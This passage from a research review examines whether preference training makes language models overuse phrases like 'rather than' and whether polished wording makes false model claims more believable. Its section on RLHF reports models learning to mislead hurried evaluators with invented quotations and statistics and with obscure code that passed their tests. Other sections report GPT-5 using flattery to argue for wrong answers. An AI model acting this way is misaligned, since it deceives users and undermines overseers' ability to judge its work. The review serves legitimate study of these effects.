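| HelpSteer2 (rated by people) | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| HelpSteer3 (rated by people) | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

People chose responses with "rather than" at least as readily as the model judges did, but the phrase may not be the reason. A response that compares two options may be more thorough and more likely to contain "rather than", and raters may have rewarded the thoroughness.

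Comparing two versions of one sentence avoids much of this problem. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from research papers and deleted the "rather than" clause from each. Four reward models all scored the full sentences higher on average, by 0.83 to 2.46 points. But the full sentences are also longer and contain more information. Replacing the "rather than" clause with one of the same length that drew no contrast still produced 54% to 70% of the gain, which suggests that most of the apparent preference for "rather than" came from the additional text.

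The original clause still scored 0.26 to 1.13 points higher than its replacement. Part of this difference could come from what the clause says, since a single replacement can't separate the effect of a contrast's form from that of its content. All four reward models also belong to one family. In three of the four, the clause raised the score more in sentences that had annoyed the first reader than in the others.

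Changing only the word order keeps the content more nearly constant. Peng and colleagues compared the Mandarin "not X, but Y" with "Y, not X" in answers that a model had rated equally good in other respects. Excluding ties, three reward models gave "not X, but Y" the higher score in 73% to 78% of comparisons. A fourth was nearly neutral at 55%, and a fifth favored the other order.

One answer in that study attributed Lionel Messi's World Cup title not to finally winning, but to trading twenty-odd years for redemption. Nobody in the conversation had reduced the title to winning, and a team earns the title by winning the final. A model judge still chose this sentence over the reordered version because it "reads smoothly and passionately," despite being "slightly odd logically."

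### How a small preference could grow

The preferences in these data are slight, yet preference training could turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater will choose one response over the other. If a response scores d points more than its rival, that probability is

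1 / (1 + e^(–d))

An advantage of 0.2 raises the probability of being chosen from 50% to only 55%, which multiplies the odds by 1.22. This is realistic, because the human raters of HelpSteer3 favored "rather than" by a similar factor, 1.24.

Preference training does not aim to reproduce this 55%. It looks for the mix of responses with the highest average reward, less a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose a share p of a model's responses contain some phrase, that the phrase adds 0.2 to the reward, and that the responses are otherwise equally good. Training moves the share to q. The gain in reward depends on 0.2q, and the penalty is a weight β multiplied by

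q ln(q/p) + (1 – q) ln((1 – q)/(1 – p))

This expression, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and grows as they separate. At the best value of q, a tiny further increase would add exactly as much penalty as reward. Setting the two rates of change equal gives

0.2 = β × [ln(q/(1 – q)) – ln(p/(1 – p))]

The terms in brackets are the log odds of the phrase after and before training, so training raises the log odds by 0.2/β. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes 0.1 as the standard default for β in direct preference optimization, the best-known method that trains on raters' choices without a separate reward model. When β is 0.1, the log odds rise by 2, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. A phrase that appeared in 10% of responses before training, with odds of 1 to 9, would then have odds of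 about 0.82 to 1 and appear in about 45% of responses.

The result depends heavily on the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 1, the share would rise only from 10% to 12%, but with a weight of 0.05 it would reach 86%. The calculation assumes that training continues until it finds the best possible mix, whereas developers normally stop well before that. It shows that a mild preference among raters can produce a model that uses a phrase constantly, but it doesn't measure how much any actual model changed.

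### What happened in real training runs

Tülu 3 allows a direct check, because its developers released versions from each stage of training. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three versions with 8 billion parameters write the same papers as the Claude models. The table shows the rate of "rather than" per 1,000 words in their first drafts, and how many of the 91 drafts contained it.

| Version of Tülu 3 | From 2019 abstracts | From 2026 abstracts | Drafts with the phrase |
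|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 0.04 | 0.44 | 14 |
| After preference training | 0.09 | 0.22 | 18 |
| Final model | 0.04 | 0.21 | 16 |

The final model had also trained on problems with checkable answers. Neither later stage clearly increased use of the phrase, and all three versions used it far less than the newer commercial models did.

The idealized calculation would not predict a large increase, because the raters of the Tülu 3 data favored "rather than" by a factor of only 1.09. With a penalty weight of 0.1, that would multiply the odds of the phrase by about 2.4 and raise the number of drafts containing it from 14 to about 27. The actual number was 18. This suggests that real training has a weaker effect than the idealized version, at least for this phrase, but the counts are small. The test is also weak evidence about a company whose raters have a stronger preference.

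In Mandarin, by contrast, Peng and colleagues found that "not X, but Y" became more frequent across five families of open models after fine-tuning on examples. It rose again after preference training in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families that had a preference-trained version. For Tülu 3, this second increase was 0.154 uses per 10,000 characters, which is small compared with the commercial models' rates of 1.1 to 3.1.

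The preference data don't explain even this small rise. Across the 271,958 preference pairs for Tülu 3, the Mandarin construction appeared in 86 of the preferred responses and 75 of the rejected ones. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratio was 0.95 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.33), which shows no clear preference either way. The construction may have spread along with a broader change in style. The two Tülu 3 results can both be right, since they concern different phrases, languages and tasks.

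Other evidence suggests that the training stage responsible may vary from model to model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrows the range of continuations a model is likely to write. In the smaller OLMo 2 model, fine-tuning on examples narrowed it by 42% and preference training by 21%. In the larger one, the figures were 15% and 26%. A narrower range could make a model repeat any favored phrase more often, though it doesn't by itself mean more antithesis.

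Preference training can also fail to reduce the figure of speech it targets. Boggia trained a small open model on 570 pairs of responses in which the preferred version lacked emphatic corrections. The model learned to rank those pairs correctly, but its use of emphatic corrections in new Italian texts rose slightly, from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Fine-tuning on examples of plain prose did reduce them. If this small experiment is typical, the example answers that developers choose could affect these habits more than raters' preferences do.

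### Tracing a habit to its source

The clearest case of a reward changing a model's vocabulary is ChatGPT's use of "goblin", which rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI later found that users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned "goblin". One reward signal, designed to encourage that personality, scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

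The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy instruction, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training, even though the reward applied only to responses with the instruction. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop can strengthen such habits: rewarded responses contain the word, developers reuse some of them as fine-tuning examples, and the next model uses the word more easily. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data did contain many mentions of goblins.

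The evidence that training caused the overuse of "goblin" is strong, because OpenAI identified a reward that favored the word and watched the word spread during training. However, the company does not describe retraining a model without the reward to see whether the overuse disappeared. Nobody has published a similar investigation of antithesis or three-part phrases in a commercial model. It would be harder, because a phrase like "rather than" has many more legitimate uses than "goblin" does.

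Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that training models to appear honest and careful makes them use "rather than" more. They tested part of this idea with UltraFeedback, whose creators had added a randomly chosen instruction to the prompt for each response. Because the choice was random, differences between the groups are effects of the instructions. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest multiplied the odds of using "rather than" by 1.15, "not X but Y" by 1.34, and "not only … but" by 0.68.

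Asking models to state their level of confidence had the opposite effect on "rather than", lowering its odds by 15%. So a general request for honesty seems to lead models to correct and disavow claims more often, while a request to state confidence does not. The experiment used models from 2023 and changed their instructions but not their training, so it doesn't show that training for honesty has the same effect.

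Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that having raters compare responses in pairs makes the problem worse. A rater who sees "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" once may take it as a sign of care. She doesn't see the eight similar phrases in a full paper, so her choice can't reflect how tiresome the repetition becomes. This would explain why raters reward a construction that annoys readers of whole papers, but no experiment has yet compared raters who see single responses with raters who see many.

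Boggia suggests two other possible causes, the advertising and motivational writing in the text that models first learn from and raters' preference for confident answers. He says his account of preference training is an inference. Zamaraeva and colleagues also mention Salvaggio's proposal that "it's not X, it's Y" comes from training on problems with checkable answers. Boggia cites a study by Reinhart and colleagues in which fine-tuned models differed more from human writers than models that had only been pretrained. This makes the later stages of training the more likely source, but it doesn't show which stage is responsible.

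There is good evidence that recent commercial models overuse some figures, that many raters and reward models favor some of the same constructions, and that a reward can spread a verbal habit. But it is still a conjecture that raters' preferences caused the rise of antithesis in those models. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment that could test it. Researchers would train copies of one model on preference data that differed only in whether the preferred responses contained antithesis, and repeat the training several times to allow for chance. If the copies trained to prefer antithesis then used it more, the preference data would be the cause.

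## Do people believe false model claims more when they are well phrased?

A model trained on raters' choices can learn to win approval by making wrong answers more convincing, even though developers hope that raters will choose correct ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training with a reward model.

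The study used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was too long to read closely in that time. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could test the program with inputs they wrote themselves. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments and were not told whether the model had gone through preference training.

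For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Students in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, with an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

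| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which ones it missed. With the first reward model, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They did not seem to make less effort when judging the trained model, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

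Wen and colleagues also trained models using the true answers as the reward. People believed these models' wrong answers far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding answers that look right to a hurried judge.

### What persuaded the evaluators

Wen and colleagues read the wrong answers alongside the evaluators' comments to find out why those answers were convincing. One question asked what redirecting funds toward open-access journals could do. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that it would increase publishers' funds, and supported it with invented quotations full of economic figures. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics" indicated that the answer was correct. But the figures were about gains to the British and Australian economies, so they would have been little evidence for the answer even if they had been real.

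Before training, the model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. It sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, it stuck to one answer, and the errors in its reasoning were harder to spot.

Wen and colleagues did not count how often each of these misled someone, so we can't say how much of the effect came from phrasing. Their examples suggest it was a small share. Invented statistics and selected quotations are false or one-sided evidence, and would mislead a reader in plain prose too. Consistency is closer to phrasing, because it makes an argument easier to follow. But readers are right to distrust an argument that contradicts itself, so by making arguments more consistent, training removed a useful warning sign.

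After training, the model's incorrect programs misled people in a different way, by being harder to read. Their logic was more tangled, and they had fewer of the small named functions that help a reader follow the code. The students therefore relied more on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of them, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

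The evaluators approved more wrong programs when the code was harder to read, which is the opposite of what the fluency explanation predicts. The rise in their error rate from 31.3% to 45.7% is good evidence that people can approve bad work, but no evidence that good phrasing makes them do so.

### Was the training realistic?

The models had only 7 billion parameters each and are now long out of date. There is also a dispute about how they were trained. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each passage to about 480 tokens during training. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two possible answers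 and the argument itself.

A model in that position can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. They then switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and made some smaller changes. With these changes, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%.

Missing text does not fully explain the original drop in accuracy. When Chandna and colleagues cut the text again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on the particular model and settings.

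Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. For the programs, they found that the original experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues replied that real raters also work with limited information, so the cuts were a realistic part of the design. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention the cuts.

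The dispute is about why the models produced misleading answers and does not affect the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training. The flaw also makes the study more informative about phrasing. A reward model that had no access to the passage could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded by itself, and people who did have the passage were then fooled more often. So training can make arguments more plausible without making them more accurate, at least when the reward does not depend on the facts. It is uncertain how much ordinary training does this.

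*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence. After preference training, the share of a model's responses that received the highest satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On one of the benchmarks, empty rhetoric became more common, but so did vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading, so the higher ratings can't be attributed to the rhetoric alone. Evaluators may also be satisfied with a response without believing it.

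### Longer explanations

A better way to study presentation is to keep the answer fixed and change the text around it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this with difficult multiple-choice questions and trivia in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). People in the United States read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

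In the second of two experiments, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 or 34. The version with no explanation was about nine words long and gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none.

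The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If we picked one right and one wrong answer at random, a participant would have trusted the right one more 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the nine-word versions. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between 54% and 57% was not reliable.

The extra confidence was unearned, because each answer was equally likely to be true whatever the length of its explanation. But longer explanations also contain more reasons, so the experiment changed the content as well as the wording. A reader might sensibly, but mistakenly, expect these models' answers to be better when they came with reasons. The models, which included GPT-3.5, were right only 50% to 63% of the time on the chosen questions. A more accurate model's explanations might reveal its errors more or less often.

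### A confident tone

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the model sounded. People trusted answers that began with "I am sure" much more than those that began with "I am not sure". Unlike a rhyme, these openings are claims about how reliable the answer is. If a model sounded sure only when it was usually right, readers would be justified in trusting its confident answers more.

Models don't reliably match the confidence of their wording to the accuracy of their answers. In their review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) tested how five commercial models used words that strengthen or weaken a claim. In some cases the words matched the accuracy of the answers perfectly, and in others the more confident answers were less often correct. The review also describes a Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from short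 extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing matched pairs of model text. The researchers showed each of 800 people a single case, which consisted of an image, a description of a social situation, and a model's judgment, with its reasoning, of whether someone's behavior was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also changed the tone by swapping a few words, using ones such as "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "clear" in a confident one.

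| Tone | Said the reasoning had an error | Agreement with the judgment (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the system's tone was confident, but they were not noticeably more inclined to agree with its judgment or trust it. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize the reasoning less. Similarly, more people got the Moses question wrong when it was in clear print, apparently because they checked it less.

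People reported an error about 58% of the time on average across the three kinds of flawed reasoning. The figures in the first column are well below that for all three tones, so they seem to include the cases with sound reasoning, where 15.5% of people reported an error that wasn't there. Part of the effect could be that a confident tone makes people less willing to report any error, real or imaginary. That can't be all of it if the effect was strongest for missing steps, as Park and colleagues say, but comparing the tones separately for sound and flawed reasoning would be more informative than the average.

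The results also don't rule out an effect of tone on belief. Given the reported margins of error, the true gap in agreement between the confident and hedged versions could range from about –0.2 to 0.4 points. Tonković and Marković found a gap of 0.24 for rhyme, also on a seven-point scale, and an effect of that size could easily have gone undetected here. Moral judgments are also less suitable than factual claims for testing this, since readers have their own opinions about what is acceptable.

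People who missed an error agreed with the judgment almost as much as those who read sound reasoning, averaging 4.08 compared with 4.21. Those who noticed an error averaged 3.30. If a confident tone does cause people to miss errors, it should raise agreement indirectly. But by these figures, even if noticing errors is what lowers agreement, 10 more people in 100 missing an error would raise average agreement by only about 0.08 points, which is too little for the experiment to detect.

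A third study suggests how plausible text might mislead careful readers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three members of a research team evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. Some questions were about things that don't exist, such as an invented summit on AI and democracy. Gemini described the summit's results and cited respectable sources on related subjects. Oliveira and colleagues report that as the evaluation became more demanding, the evaluators relied more on the surface of an answer and accepted well-formed errors as credible.

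The study had three evaluators, all from the team, so it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. Nobody rewrote the same errors in clumsy prose to see whether the evaluators would catch more of them. The invented summit also came with real references, so the apparent evidence, rather than the writing, could have misled an evaluator.

### Models against human persuaders

If polished writing makes false claims more believable, models should be especially good at defending them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in short text conversations. Participants first answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, either GPT-5 or another participant, and could change their answers. The researchers chose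 which answer the advisor had to defend.

GPT-5 succeeded in 83% of trials and human advisors in 65%. These totals include conversations in which the advisor defended the answer the participant had already given. In the fifth conversation, where the advisor always disagreed with the participant, GPT-5 succeeded about 71% of the time and human advisors about 48%.

| Advisor in the fifth conversation | Defending the right answer | Defending the wrong answer |
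|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% |

The model's lead was 13 points when it defended the right answer and 30 points when it defended the wrong one. This would fit with models being able to make a weak case look strong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model's success also fell by 15 points when it defended the wrong answer, so whether the answer was right probably still made some difference.

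Many things besides phrasing could explain the model's lead. GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long as people's and used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. The human advisors were ordinary participants and often knew little about the question. Even when they had to defend the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model.

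In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 420 students were each given a wrong answer to the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). For some, a model stated in a single line that the wrong answer was correct, and 17% accepted it. For others, the model argued for the wrong answer in conversation, and 42% accepted it. The conversation therefore raised acceptance of the same claim by 25 percentage points. Style may explain some of that increase, but the conversation also included arguments, many of them false, and replies to the student's objections.

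Jones and colleagues also looked for strategies associated with success across all four experiments. Flattery was the only one that predicted success from the advisor's opening message alone, with odds about 2.5 times as high when it was used. Praise has no bearing on whether an answer is right, so this suggests that manner matters. But the experiments didn't randomly assign advisors to flatter, and advisors may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree.

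### Style and the amount of information

Much larger experiments on political persuasion suggest that models persuade mostly through the number of claims they make. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than any other strategy. Recasting the issue in terms of the other person's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction.

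Strategies that produced more checkable claims also persuaded more people, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. But the extra claims were less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The false claims probably didn't cause the increase in persuasion, since telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

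So some of the credibility in these conversations was unearned, but it came with the number of claims rather than their wording. Wording may still matter. All eight strategies used a model's fluent prose, so the experiment didn't measure how persuasive the same facts would have been in awkward sentences.

The writing varies more when models are compared with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models moved political opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The models wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

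The researchers then limited a model to replies of human length at human speed. Its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. If a model's sentences were much more convincing than a good human writer's, the limited model should have stayed ahead. It also had the advantage of making more checkable claims, about 12 per conversation, while the reported gains from coaching imply that the debaters made between four and five. But debaters are also good with words, so the study may have compared two kinds of polished writing.

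The evidence is mixed on whether words that express conviction help explain why models are more persuasive than people. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude's more frequent use of words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" statistically accounted for part of its advantage over people paid to persuade. In the experiments with debaters, models used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce the models' advantage. Neither analysis can show whether the words themselves persuade, because a writer who says "definitely" may also be making a stronger argument.

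How much more persuasive models are than people also varies a great deal. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which predates the newest of these experiments, found no consistent difference between them. The models wrote fluently in all of the studies it combined, so fluency alone can't make them reliably more persuasive than people.

Cleaner evidence is lacking partly because style is hard to separate from length. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that asking a model for a more persuasive style also changes how much it writes, and that limiting the length can make the text less persuasive. An experiment that varies only whether the model is told to "be persuasive" therefore can't isolate the effect of phrasing.

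Readers have trouble noticing when claims are false. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

### Readers who recognize a machine

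Polished phrasing may also make readers trust a model less if they recognize it as machine-like. The "rather than" study by Zamaraeva and colleagues found that such phrasing annoys some readers.

Comments in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) suggest that readers may judge a text's style differently once they learn that AI helped write it. One reader said that the text had seemed well written but now felt as though it "lacked a soul". Others objected to a "mechanical" or "unnatural" style, and 144 responses questioned the author's credibility or expertise. These readers explained their reactions after being told about the AI, and might not have found the style mechanical otherwise.

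Experiments that label a text as AI-generated have had mixed results. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes two of them. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles, all written by human hosts, and told them that some hosts had used an AI writing assistant. People rated those hosts as less trustworthy. In 2024, Li and Yang put the label on both human writing and AI-generated misinformation, and found no significant effect on how accurate or credible people thought the texts were.

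The two studies asked about different things, which may explain the conflict. A guest could think less of a host for having AI write his profile and still believe his apartment has two bedrooms. But this can't explain every result. According to a 2024 paper by Altay and Gilardi, listed in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated even when the headlines are true or a person wrote them.

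Labeling an argument as AI-generated also does not seem to make it much less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not reduce the effect of messages. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 94% of the people advised by GPT-5 correctly said afterwards that their advisor was an AI, yet it persuaded more people than human advisors did. Of the nine people who took it for a human, 89% were persuaded, compared with 69% of the rest, but nine is far too few to draw a conclusion from. Participants may also have recognized the AI by its speed, since it produced text almost five times as fast as people.

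None of these experiments directly tests whether readers distrust the phrasing. They use labels to change what readers believe about a text's source, while the wording stays the same. To find out whether the style itself puts readers off, researchers would have to vary the style without saying who wrote the text.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people tire of a model's style. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, models became less persuasive as the experiment went on, while human persuaders did not. The researchers suggest that participants may have grown resistant to repetitive sentence patterns and rhetoric, or to attempts to persuade them of wrong answers, which would be unrelated to style.

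Jones and colleagues found that learning to distrust a bad advisor depends on finding out the right answers. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right before persuaded 67% of them of a final wrong answer, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ reliably. Maynard's suggestion that readers may adjust to fluent models, as they did to advertising, therefore seems most plausible for subjects where mistakes soon come to light, and less plausible for subjects like history or medicine, where someone who asks a model a question may never find out that it was wrong.

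### The same claim, plain and polished

None of the studies above tested the same model claim in both plain and aphoristic wording. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length, Park and colleagues varied a few words expressing confidence, and the persuasion experiments varied whole conversations. The experiments on rhyming and mirrored sayings compared matched pairs, but the pairs were not factual claims.

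The effect of mirrored phrasing on ratings of sayings ranged from 0.7% to 2.5% of the scale. If it carried over to factual claims by a model, a reader who gave a plainly worded false answer a 60% chance of being right would give a mirrored version about 61% or 62%. A difference that small would be hard to detect in any of the studies in this section, so the failure to find a difference in agreement between confident and hedged reasoning, for example, doesn't count against an effect of this size.

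A small effect of phrasing on a single claim could still be worth measuring, even though information appears to have a larger effect. In the political experiments of 2025, instructing a model to use facts added 2.3 points to its effect over a whole conversation, which is about as much as the largest effect of mirroring on a single sentence. The first figure measures opinion about a policy and the second measures the apparent truth of a saying, so comparing them can't establish whether information or phrasing matters more.

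A model's answer may contain many well-phrased sentences, and nobody knows how their effects combine. Each could add a little credibility to the whole answer, or readers could notice the pattern after a few and start to discount it. This question matters more for chat models than for proverbs, which people usually encounter one at a time.

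## How can the effect of wording be measured apart from the effect of content?

To measure how much phrasing adds to belief in a model's claims, researchers need to show readers the same factual claim in plain and in memorable wording. This is difficult because almost any change that makes a sentence more quotable can also change what it asserts. When researchers can't rewrite the text, as when they analyze millions of votes from a public website, they can adjust for style statistically, but the results are harder to interpret.

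### A matched-pair experiment, step by step

Researchers first choose claims whose truth they can check, half true and half false. The claims should be unfamiliar, so that readers can't simply recall the answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test of reward models, includes a false answer that differs from the true one by a single word. The false answer describes Schrödinger's cat as a thought experiment about quantum "entanglement" when the correct word is "superposition". Wording can hardly affect judgments of claims that nearly everyone accepts or rejects, and a pilot test of the plainly worded versions can identify these claims.

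Next, the researchers write a plain and a memorable version of each claim. Suppose the plain version is "Bread kept cold soon goes stale" and the memorable one is "Bread kept cold soon grows old." Both have six words and sound equally certain. But this pair would need more work, because a reader might take "grows old" to mean "goes moldy." Cold slows mold, so that reader would be right to reject the rhyming version.

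People other than the researchers check each pair by asking whether any situation would make one version true and the other false. Asking only whether the two versions mean the same is too lenient, because the students who checked the sayings in the 1999 rhyme experiment passed several pairs that differ in meaning. The checkers also rate how natural each version sounds, to catch awkward synonyms. The researchers compare lengths and drop any pair in which only one version contains a word such as "may", "always" or "definitely".

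Researchers should also make sure that style doesn't give away which claims are true. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, trains simple classifiers to tell preferred responses from rejected ones by style alone. Researchers could train the same kind of classifier on their true and false claims. If it can separate them, readers might be able to do so too without judging the content.

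Each reader then sees only one version of each claim, assigned at random, because readers who saw both might guess the purpose of the study. Half of the claims each reader sees are in plain wording and half are in memorable wording. Readers rate how likely each claim is to be true, ideally for a bonus that depends on accuracy, which gives them a reason to report what they believe even if they admire the phrasing.

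To measure the effect of a delay, researchers ask readers to rate half of the claims immediately and the other half a week later. Readers should rate each claim only once, because Ye and colleagues found that judging a statement's truth the first time nearly removes the later effect of repetition. When readers first see the claims they will rate later, they need a different task, such as saying how interesting each one is.

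Because the wording is assigned at random, a difference in average ratings can't be due to the readers or the topics of the claims. It could still be due to a difference in meaning that the checkers missed.

### Discriminating between claims and leaning toward "true"

*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* explains that readers may accept a false claim because they are bad at telling true claims from false ones, or because they are inclined to call any claim true. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these separately. Sensitivity (d') measures how well people tell true claims from false ones. Response bias (c) measures which answer they lean toward, with negative values indicating a lean toward "true".

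Both measures use a function z that turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50%, 0.524 for 70% and –0.524 for 30%. If H is the share of true claims that people accept and F is the share of false claims that they accept, then

d' = z(H) – z(F)

c = –½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The figures in this table are invented to show how the measures work.

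| Wording | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Memorable | 76% | 38% | 1.01 | –0.20 |

For the memorable wording, z(H) is 0.706 and z(F) is –0.305. Their difference is 1.01, and half their sum with the sign reversed is –0.20. These readers tell true claims from false ones about as well as before, but they lean toward answering "true". Memorable wording makes them accept 6 more of every 100 true claims and 8 more of every 100 false ones.

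Overall accuracy would barely reflect this change. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the readers judge 70% of claims correctly when the wording is plain and 69% when it is memorable, because the extra true claims they accept nearly offset the extra false ones.

The invented rates for plain wording are fairly realistic. In the second study of *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, people accepted 66% of true information and 24% of false information on average, which gives a d' of 1.12 and a c of 0.15. They told true from false about as well as the invented readers but leaned slightly toward answering "false". The first study's rates, 46% and 28%, give a d' of only 0.48.

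A shift in the criterion c could mean either that readers became less demanding or that the wording made every claim seem a little better supported. The two explanations would produce identical figures if the wording added the same amount of apparent support to true and false claims.

In the experiment, readers' extra belief in memorable claims is unearned, because the same share of memorable and plain claims, half, is false. In ordinary use, memorable claims might be true more or less often than plain ones. To find out whether readers are justified in believing them more there, researchers would also need to check a large sample of model answers and compare how often each kind of claim is true.

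### How many readers and how many claims?

In the simplest design, the researchers calculate one number for each reader, the average rating of the memorable claims minus the average rating of the plain ones. They then test whether the mean of these differences is above zero. The standardized paired difference is that mean divided by the standard deviation of the differences across readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardized difference of 0.1 at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

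((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.1)² = 784 readers

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the power of the test. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many readers. If a fifth of the readers don't return for the delayed test, the researchers must recruit 980 to keep 784.

This standardized difference grows with the number of claims each reader rates, unlike the effect of 0.09 in the first study of mirrored sayings, which used the standard deviation of single ratings. Suppose memorable wording adds 0.2 points to a rating, and each reader's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. With two claims in each wording, the standardized difference is 0.1 and the study needs 784 readers. With 20 claims in each, it is about 0.32 and 78 readers are enough.

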